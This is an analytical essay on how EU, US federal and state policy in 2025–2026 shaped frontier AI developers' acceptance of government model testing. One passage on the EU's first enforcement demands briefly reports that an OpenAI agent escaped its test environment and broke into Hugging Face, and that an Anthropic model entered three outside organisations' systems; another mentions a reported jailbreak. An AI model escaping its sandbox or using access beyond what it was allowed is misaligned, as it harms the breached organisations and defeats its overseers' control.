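In May, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model. The Commission had also met Anthropic four or five times, with less success (The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*). Anthropic then declined to meet members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesman, responded that the Commission would ensure it got access to Anthropic's Mythos, "if needed", once its powers started (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new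 model*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, also said that access to models would "become mandatory" in August where necessary (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

These were explicit threats with a set date, and no legislature had to vote again to carry them out. On June 1, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic would let ENISA join Project Glasswing, Anthropic's scheme for giving key organisations early access to Mythos. This was only an offer, and Reuters' *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic over possible future access* (2026) reported that the Commission spoke that day of "possible future access".

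Eleven days later the US government barred foreigners from using Mythos 5, the version Anthropic had just given to selected partners. By June 27 the government had cleared Anthropic to restore access for certain American organisations (Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations* (2026)). ENISA got access later, and on September 10 Regnier confirmed that it was testing the model (The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026)). By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

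The order of events fits the theory that a legal threat produces access. Anthropic turned down a meeting, officials reminded it that enforcement powers would begin in August, and Anthropic made an offer within weeks. ENISA got the model five weeks after the powers began. But OpenAI's offer had also made Anthropic look uncooperative, and the American restrictions may explain much of the delay between June and September.

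ENISA also helps to defend European networks and does not enforce the AI Act. Giving it access to Mythos was a smaller concession than giving access to the AI Office, which could have used what it found to demand changes. BDM linked the access to Article 55, but that article sets out developers' duties and gives officials no right to test. Regnier credited "constructive engagement" and did not mention a formal demand. The approaching enforcement powers probably made Anthropic more willing to offer some access, and the company may have hoped that giving it to ENISA voluntarily would spare it from having to give it to the AI Office.

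The American restrictions also exposed a weakness in the Commission's powers. If the American government forbids a company to share a model with foreigners, the Commission cannot easily force the company to share it. Article 101 allows fines for intentional or negligent failures, and a company obeying an American order could argue that it had no choice. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) treated the episode as a step towards making such cut-offs normal.

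### The first demands

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, described supervision before August as very cooperative, but said the office now expected companies to have their documents ready. It also asked developers of models with systemic risk additional questions. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests, but dates them to September 1.

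Two incidents that summer gave the office something more specific to ask about. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations. On September 11 Regnier told reporters it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised this power in connection with particular incidents.

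OpenAI and Anthropic handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which cites Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In October, Virkkunen said that the office's requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used, but she did not name any company. External evaluation is thus one of the first subjects on which the Commission has demanded answers.

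Lawyers quoted by Constantin think the incidents fall outside the Act because it does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market. Their argument is strong if nobody in Europe could yet use the model, but weaker if it was already on sale there. The exemption also does not cover tests in real-world conditions, so the Commission could argue that a test that reached real companies' systems was not exempt. The developers could reply that they had meant to run a simulation. If the lawyers are right, the Commission may struggle to demand pre-deployment access under Article 92, which would leave that access voluntary in Europe too.

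By early December the Commission did not appear to have fined anyone under these rules or ordered a recall. It may be short of staff. Soares reported that the AI Office had 145 staff, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission wanted 38 more, but hiring them depended on the 2027 budget. Unlike UK AISI, the office can demand access to a model, but it might have trouble testing it well.

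Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups that wrote to the Commission before August, expected the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years. She wanted the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. This seems sensible, since developers would learn more about the Commission's intentions from one fine for a late or evasive answer than from several warnings about recalls. The office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which makes it riskier for a developer to hide a bad test result.

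### What the "digital omnibus" delayed

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act, covering both general-purpose models and "high-risk" uses such as hiring. Regnier answered that there would be no pause. In September, *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that Virkkunen still opposed a delay, although the Commission was weighing one. In November the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules as part of a package of amendments called the digital omnibus. The final version took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before many of those rules would have applied.

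| Duty or power | Original start | Start after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on new general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk (Articles 53 and 55) | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to demand information and access, require measures and fine (Articles 91–93 and 101) | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models already on sale before August 2, 2025 | August 2, 2027 | Unchanged |
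| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI content, for systems on sale before August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |

Apart from whatever they gained from the later dates for high-risk uses, frontier developers got only a four-month delay in marking the output of their existing products. The omnibus also gave the AI Office new powers over AI systems that a company builds on its own model, such as ChatGPT. The office can now inspect business premises, order access to these systems and impose daily penalties for refusing. The official reason for the delays was that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The rules for general-purpose models depend much less on either.

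A developer could still take some encouragement from the episode. Officials proposed a delay within five months of ruling one out, so their assurances about other deadlines may have become less credible. But companies had also asked for a pause in the rules on general-purpose models and did not get one.

American pressure has had similarly mixed results. In April 2025 the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission opposing the draft Code of Practice, but the Commission published the Code anyway. In July 2026, after the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price", as Soares reported. A developer might expect the Commission to hesitate before fining another American company, but the Google fine shows that it was recently willing to do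 so.

### Does the European law strengthen an American threat?

Much of the work of evaluating a model needs doing only once, so a European law can make testing in America easier. A company that has prepared documents and secure access for European regulators can reuse them for CAISI. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the spread of European rules through companies' own choices the "Brussels effect".

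But the same savings make an American law less of a threat. If European compliance cut the extra cost of the $500 million law in the earlier example to $200 million, cooperating would be worth $4 million instead of $10 million. A developer that would have refused to spend $15 million on American testing would now agree if reusing its European work cut the cost to $3 million, but not if it cut the cost only to $6 million.

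The dates suggest that lower costs alone did not bring developers to the American testers. Google signed the Code and xAI signed the Code's safety chapter in the summer of 2025, but neither made an agreement with CAISI until May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic made their agreements in August 2024, a year before the European duties began.

Developers can probably infer little about Congress from the Act, because a bill still needs 60 votes in the Senate. The Act does give American legislators a text to copy and some evidence that companies can operate under it. Developers that already comply in Europe may also spend less on fighting a similar bill at home, or support one that would bind their American rivals. But a president who describes European fines as robbery gives Republicans a reason to avoid anything that looks like a European law.

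## 2025: Washington steps back while California and New York legislate

On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on AI, one of 78 Biden-era orders and memoranda listed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The revocation removed the basis for requiring developers of very large models to report their training plans and safety tests to the government. Three days later, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) directed agencies to review everything they had done under the old order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever might hinder American "dominance" in AI.

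OpenAI's and Anthropic's testing agreements of August 2024 survived, so the federal government still had testers after it withdrew its rules. Developers' conduct in 2025 therefore gives some idea of how much their cooperation depended on the threat of a federal law.

### The US AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI

On June 3, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that officials had used national security as a cover for regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" (U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025)).

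The new mission kept the voluntary agreements and the evaluations, and CAISI would focus the evaluations on "demonstrable risks". In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by an advocacy group, MacKenzie treated the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission.

Lutnick made his promise not to regulate AI models at a gala in Washington. ETCentric dated his remarks to May 27, but the host's own account, Washington AI Network's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), puts the event on June 3. At the gala, he described CAISI as "a place where people voluntarily go".

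Lutnick could not make promises for Congress, but a developer could reasonably expect Trump to veto a strict federal testing law. The chance of such a law was therefore low whatever companies did. Under the cooperation formula, fear of it would justify very little testing.

CAISI also got the job of guarding American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. A developer facing the EU's AI Act therefore had a reason unrelated to Congress to stay on good terms with CAISI.

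### The Senate votes 99 to 1

Some Republicans also wanted to stop the states from regulating AI. At a hearing in May 2025, Ted Cruz of Texas, who leads the Senate Commerce Committee, suggested a moratorium on state AI laws. Sam Altman, who had recommended licensing to senators two years earlier, told Cruz that he could hardly imagine OpenAI complying with "50 different sets of regulation" (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*).

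The original proposal would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. Republicans put it in Trump's tax and spending bill, which was moving under the special procedure for budget bills. That procedure limits regulatory provisions, which is probably why the Senate's version attached a condition to federal funding instead. States would have had to hold off on AI rules to get certain subsidies, including a share of $500 million in new broadband funding, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*.

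The measure was the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, and White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks supported it (Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025)). But most Republican governors signed a letter against it. Some Republican senators thought their states already had valuable AI laws, and others worried about broadband grants, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025). In the House, Marjorie Taylor Greene threatened to vote against the bill unless the Senate removed the moratorium (CNN's *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium* (2025)).

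Cruz tried to save the measure through a deal with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, whose state protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices. Under the deal, the moratorium would have lasted five years and exempted some laws, such as those on child safety. Critics pointed out that states might have been unable to enforce the exempted laws if they placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Blackburn backed out and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in an amendment to remove the whole provision.

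The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 after 4 a.m. on July 1. Even Cruz voted for it. Only Thom Tillis, a Republican who opposed the wider budget bill, voted no.

The moratorium was less unpopular than the margin suggests. Cruz thought the compromise could have "passed easily" with Blackburn's support. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that opposed the moratorium, also thought that hours before the vote it had looked as though it might survive. Once the deal collapsed, its supporters had little to gain by backing a moratorium that would fail anyway.

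The vote is also weak evidence of whether senators were willing to regulate AI themselves. A senator could have voted to remove the moratorium to protect a state law on deepfakes or save broadband grants, and still have opposed a federal testing law. Blackburn called it "frustrating" that Congress had been unable to legislate on new technology, and praised the states for doing so.

The result mattered to developers because it left state legislatures free to act. The Senate could therefore strengthen the threat of state law without voting to regulate anything. Suppose a developer thought that cooperating with testers was worth $40 million because it made a strict state law less likely. If the developer saw a 50% chance that the moratorium would block any such law, cooperation was worth only $20 million. If the vote then cut that chance to 10%, the value rose to $36 million.

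### The executive order against state laws

By December, Congress had twice declined to override state AI laws, Alexandra Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology noted in a statement quoted in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026). On December 11, Trump instead signed an executive order against those laws.

The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called on Congress to pass a "minimally burdensome national standard". In the meantime, the attorney general had to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the commerce secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" ones. States with laws on the list could lose part of their remaining broadband money. Other agencies had to consider whether they could attach similar conditions to their own grants.

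The order did not cancel any state law, as the law firm Baker Botts explained in *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026). An executive order cannot do that on its own, so the administration had to persuade judges that a state law violated the Constitution or conflicted with existing federal rules. Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War* described these arguments as powerful in theory but fragile or untested in practice. California's SB 53 could be challenged under the First Amendment because it makes companies publish information.

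The attorney general set up the task force in January 2026, and in April the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) described this as apparently the administration's first attempt since the order to have a court strike down a state AI law. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported that the Colorado law was the only state law the order had singled out.

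The federal government was now threatening state legislatures with lawsuits and lost grants if they regulated AI developers. New York's governor still signed a frontier AI law eight days after Trump's order, and Illinois followed in July 2026.

### What California enacted

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and the new law took effect on January 1, 2026 (Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025)). Its main duties apply to developers that use more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. It addresses catastrophic risks, meaning those that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

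The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires these companies to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments. Every three months, they must normally send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects safety staff who report dangers.

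The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face the main duties, so the fine alone is unlikely to change a developer's behavior.

Lawmakers had considered a stricter version. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists their concessions to opponents. They dropped independent audits due to start in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and removed the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers. Anthropic supported the bill. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it.

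SB 53 gives government testers no access to models. A large developer must disclose to what extent outside evaluators helped assess each new model, but it can comply by disclosing that none did.

SB 53 could still affect voluntary testing, because it requires companies to follow their own frameworks. If a developer's framework promises to give CAISI every model before release, breaking that promise could bring a fine. The developer can withdraw the promise, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. A cautious lawyer might advise the company not to make the promise at all. The law may therefore discourage public commitments to government testing without discouraging the testing itself.

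Voluntary promises did not prevent SB 53. Legislators acknowledged that the major developers had made safety frameworks an industry practice, but found that not all of these developers reported enough to protect the public. The promises may have made the law easier to pass, since it largely required what the more careful companies were already doing. CSIS likewise found that, across the states, modest bills that mirrored industry practice became law while stricter ones failed.

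### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, on condition that lawmakers amend it, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. She objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, also reported pressure from the technology industry.

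The amendments, which Hochul signed in March 2026, made the law much more like SB 53. They cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). CSIS found that the amended law also lacks the outside evaluation requirements and whistleblower protections that were in earlier versions.

New York's law is stricter than California's in some ways. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York may therefore be able to tighten its law without another vote, while California's officials can only recommend that the legislature change which companies and models SB 53 covers.

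Illinois went further when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes it as the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the company is complying with the law, which may involve reading documents more than testing models. The fines match New York's, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

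| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 19, 2025; amended March 27, 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety frameworks and audits a year later |
| Outside checks | Disclose whether used | Disclose whether used | Yearly independent audit |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
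| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Access for government testers | Not required | Not required | Not required |

Dougherty (2026) reported lawmakers' estimate that the three states account for about 40% of the American AI market. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concluded that the states had in effect set a national standard, because developers will offer the same models across the country.

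Developers had much better reason to expect a state law after September 2025 than after the veto of SB 1047. But the laws that passed were much easier to obey, so developers had little reason to accept testing just to avoid them. The risk was that states might later add stricter duties, as Illinois did with audits.

### Testing continued but did not spread

*AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) reported that in September 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were still sharing models with government testers in the United States and Britain. It described OpenAI and Anthropic as growing closer to the testers while the industry retreated from its public promises. Hersey saw this as an attempt to prevent strict American and British rules.

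Campaigners worried that Google DeepMind was breaking its promises by releasing models in a new way. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a likely example. Google opened an "experimental" version to the public in March 2025, about three weeks before it published a safety report. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its safety document in August. A late report lets the public down, but it doesn't show whether government testers saw the model before release.

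No further American developer signed an agreement with CAISI in 2025. Google, Microsoft and xAI did not sign until May 2026, after what Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called a sharp change in the White House's approach. Google may therefore have shared its models mainly with the British in 2025.

OpenAI and Anthropic continued with the testing even after a federal testing law had become very unlikely, though they may have cooperated less fully than before. This is some evidence against the theory that fear of Congress sustained the testing.

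The cost of starting could explain why the developers already taking part stayed and others did not join. Suppose secure access costs $12 million to set up and each round of tests costs another $3 million. If the remaining threat of a law made a round worth $4 million to a developer, one that had already paid for the set-up would continue, while a newcomer, who would have to spend $15 million, would probably wait. A weak threat could therefore have produced this pattern, but so could useful advice from the tests with no threat.

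State legislatures also remained a threat, although none of their laws required companies to give CAISI access. Federal testing could still support OpenAI's argument against SB 1047 that the federal government should handle the most serious risks. If companies kept the tests going for this reason, they feared the California and New York legislatures more than Congress, which would fit Hersey's interpretation.

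The events of 2025 add most support to the idea that developers accept government testing for the technical help, which stays useful after the threat of a law fades and doesn't depend on new public promises. Concern for reputation fits less well, since a company trying to impress the public would be unlikely to retreat from its pledges. But technical help doesn't explain why Google, Microsoft and xAI stayed out of CAISI's agreements for so long, unless they thought their own staff or other testers were good enough.

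Federal contracts do not explain it either. In December 2025 the Defense Department made Google's Gemini the first system on its new AI platform. Lau and colleagues described this as the military's largest deployment of generative AI so far. Google signed with CAISI five months later, so the department evidently did not require an agreement with CAISI as a condition of doing business.

Developers probably had little fear of the executive in 2025 either, because the administration had promised not to regulate them and was trying to protect them from the states. They still had reason to keep its goodwill, since they wanted its help against state laws and European rules. Continuing to work with Lutnick's centre was a fairly easy way for OpenAI and Anthropic to do that.

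## January to August 2026: the executive branch presses developers without a new law

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding software flaws to be safe for general release, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. The Trump administration had spent the previous year promising not to regulate AI developers. By mid-June, without asking Congress for a law, it had ordered a review scheme for unreleased models and forced two Anthropic models off the market.

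The administration changed course because models could now find and exploit serious software flaws with little human help. Mondaq (2026) named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber among the models behind the shift. The same model can help a hospital repair its systems or help a criminal break into them, so the government had a strong interest in getting these models to defenders first.

Some observers suspected Anthropic of exaggerating. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* sympathised with cynics who treat the company's warnings as marketing, and noted that Anthropic released a version of Mythos with guardrails only two months later. But UK AISI had tested Mythos and published its findings within a week of the announcement, so officials did not have to rely on Anthropic's word.

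At first the White House made informal requests. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* pointed out that the White House had no specific authority to block a model, and that Anthropic could in theory have ignored the requests. But Anthropic had reason to be careful, because since February the Defense Department had been trying to designate it a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over safeguards on military uses of its models.

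The White House also floated reviewing new models the way the Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines. It backed away from the idea by mid-May after the industry objected, according to SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*.

### CAISI's agreements in May

On May 5, CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements cover evaluations before and after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). MeriTalk reported that CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

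CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, which suggests that it stayed busy through the administration's hands-off year. The total doesn't show how long each test lasted, how much access testers had, or whether any developer changed a model as a result.

The centre's director, Chris Fall, was newly appointed at the time. According to Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the administration's AI Action Plan, the government had hired someone else to lead the centre and fired them within days.

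### The signing that Trump called off

On May 20, the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch President Trump sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity the next afternoon. About three hours before the ceremony, with some executives already flying to Washington, the White House cancelled it. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had called the president that morning without telling other officials. He reportedly passed on an industry concern that a voluntary review could turn into a licensing system and help China catch up.

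Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order. One unnamed source said simply that the president hates regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was reportedly among the administration officials who wanted the order signed. Trump's supporters also disagreed about the order. A few days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures from Trump's political movement had urged him to make testing mandatory.

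The bargaining was largely over how early developers would submit models. The draft would have asked for them up to 90 days before release, and the final order reduced this to 30. Industry representatives had argued that the longer period would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026). Their concern was reasonable, since a developer that took part would release its model later than a competitor that didn't. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, also noted that companies had recently released six models within three months, so CAISI might have had to examine all six at once.

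The cut from 90 days to 30 is probably smaller than it looks. EDUCAUSE describes the 90 days as ending at a model's public release, whereas the 30 days end at its release to selected "trusted partners". If those partners then have the model for a month before the public does, officials could have it for about two months before its public release.

Even 30 days would be enough for the light and standard rounds of testing that UK AISI has described, which together take two to four weeks. A full investigation might take longer. The order also allows access for "up to" 30 days, so a developer could offer five days and still take part.

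The episode gave developers another reason to doubt that they needed to make concessions. Phoning the president is much easier for a company than accepting a two-month delay, and it apparently worked better than anything the companies could have offered the testers.

### What the June order provides

Trump signed the revised order, Executive Order 14409, on June 2. Most of it concerns the government's own computer networks. Section 3, which covers frontier models, gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026).

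The framework applies to "covered frontier models". The order says only that a classified benchmarking process will measure models' advanced cyber capabilities and set a threshold for coverage. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects government systems, decides which models are covered after consulting other officials. A model that was poor at hacking but very helpful to someone making a biological weapon would apparently not be covered.

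Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. If the model is covered, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before the planned release to trusted partners, subject to rules on confidentiality and intellectual property. It can also work with the government to choose those partners. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency run the process, while NIST, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role.

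Section 3 of the order does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, according to Section 3(c). This leaves a developer free to refuse access. But the disclaimer covers only Section 3, and Section 5 preserves agencies' existing authority under other laws. The government could therefore promise not to require licences under the order and still restrict a model under a different law, as it did ten days later.

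The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that developers might decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The order also provided no new funding. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* concluded that the administration felt it had to be seen to act but still had little desire to regulate the industry. This fairly describes the order's text but underestimates what officials were prepared to do outside it.

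### The export controls on Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. It gave selected partners Mythos 5, a version of the same model without the strict safeguards. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a particular company that it needs a licence for exports the general rules might otherwise allow.

The letter required a licence for any export, re-export or transfer of the two models, including to foreign people anywhere in the world (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Under American export law, letting a foreigner inside the United States use a controlled technology can count as an export, so the requirement also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

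Lutnick cited two legal provisions, according to *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, a Cyber Security News report. One is the part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies important to national security. The other is section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which concerns military intelligence users abroad. That regulation matches the reason he gave in the letter. Reuters (2026), which saw a copy, reported that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models.

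Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, presumably because it had no quick way to separate foreign users from Americans. In a statement, part of which Belshaw reproduced online, the company gave a different account of the danger. It said it understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards, but that the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic objected to recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people on such grounds, arguing that the same standard applied across the industry would essentially stop new releases.

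Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on June 15. Late in the month the department let the company restore access for certain trusted partners, and on June 30 Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement altogether, 18 days after imposing it (Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)). Government testing had become part of Fable's return to the market, since the Commerce Department's own AI lab had tested the model's new safety filter, according to the law firm Steptoe.

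In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision beforehand and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global (2026)).

Legion LegalTech, an American start-up that makes litigation software, sued the government in Washington on June 23. The company, an Anthropic customer, had built its platform on Fable 5. It asked a judge to cancel the order and described the harm to its business as "immediate, irreparable, and existential" (The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026)). Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under laws including the Export Control Reform Act (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026)).

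The argument is serious because Lutnick had used laws on the transfer of sensitive technology to control who could merely use a product. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this unprecedented. But Lutnick lifted the order a week after Legion sued, which left the court much less to decide.

### OpenAI's limited launch

OpenAI had planned to open its next model, GPT-5.6, to the public on June 26. It showed the model to officials first and, at their request, released it only to about 20 organisations that the White House had approved. Sam Altman called this "bad news" in a public post. OpenAI said it did not "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", as AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reported.

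On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argued that OpenAI must have been thinking of what had happened to Anthropic two weeks before OpenAI's own launch. This seems very likely. Every developer had just seen the government use export controls, so it did not need to threaten OpenAI with them.

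### Is voluntary testing still voluntary?

Dean Ball argued in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the June order had in practice created an approval system. He had warned of this when Trump signed the order, and he now wrote that "this analysis has proven correct". He cited the government's removal of Fable from public use and its later limits on GPT-5.6. He added that nobody, including the officials who would clear a model, knew what a company had to do to get clearance.

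Ball thought the uncertainty could do great damage. Developers earn back the cost of training a model in its first few months on sale, so each week of delay matters. Investors are also paying for data centres on the assumption that developers can sell to most of the world. According to SmarterX, he predicted that the government's approach would "break the AI industry within three to six months". By early December that had not happened, but the government had cleared the two models he was writing about.

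He was about to join OpenAI, whose product the government was holding back, but he stressed that the views were his own. He was open to early government access, and with Kevin Frazier he had earlier proposed a period in which officials could "kick the tires" of a new model. He also accepted that the risks were real and that the administration was moving in roughly the right direction.

The administration gave a different account. The order disclaims licensing, and the White House denied in a social media post that it was conducting oversight of AI models (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026, *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*). The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), presented the order as a way to promote innovation and protect computer networks. An unnamed source told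 Axios that the government had stepped in over GPT-5.6 because of its "Mythos-like" capability and was not taking a stricter approach in general (Mowshowitz, *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*). The government also maintained that OpenAI had not needed its approval, according to exploringchatgpt (2026, *Washington Clears GPT-5.6*).

The administration was right in the narrow legal sense that a developer could still refuse to admit testers. Lutnick's letter relied on export law and came after Fable's release, and OpenAI had agreed to a request. Meta still had no testing agreement in late June, and officials were pressing it to sign, with no publicly known penalty.

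But Ball was right about the most capable models. A company about to release a model as good at hacking as Mythos had to expect that the government might block the release, whether or not the company had signed anything. Testing remained formally voluntary, but releasing such a model increasingly depended on satisfying officials.

Critics disagreed about whether the administration was worried about safety. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), thought the administration's priority had become "taking down Anthropic". Transformer, in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, also suspected that the feud over military uses was continuing. Ball could not tell whether the motive was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery".

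The restrictions on GPT-5.6 are evidence against a mere vendetta against Anthropic, since OpenAI was on better terms with the government. But the government still treated the two companies considerably differently, sending OpenAI a request before its launch and Anthropic an order three days after its launch.

### A White House threat in place of a legislative one

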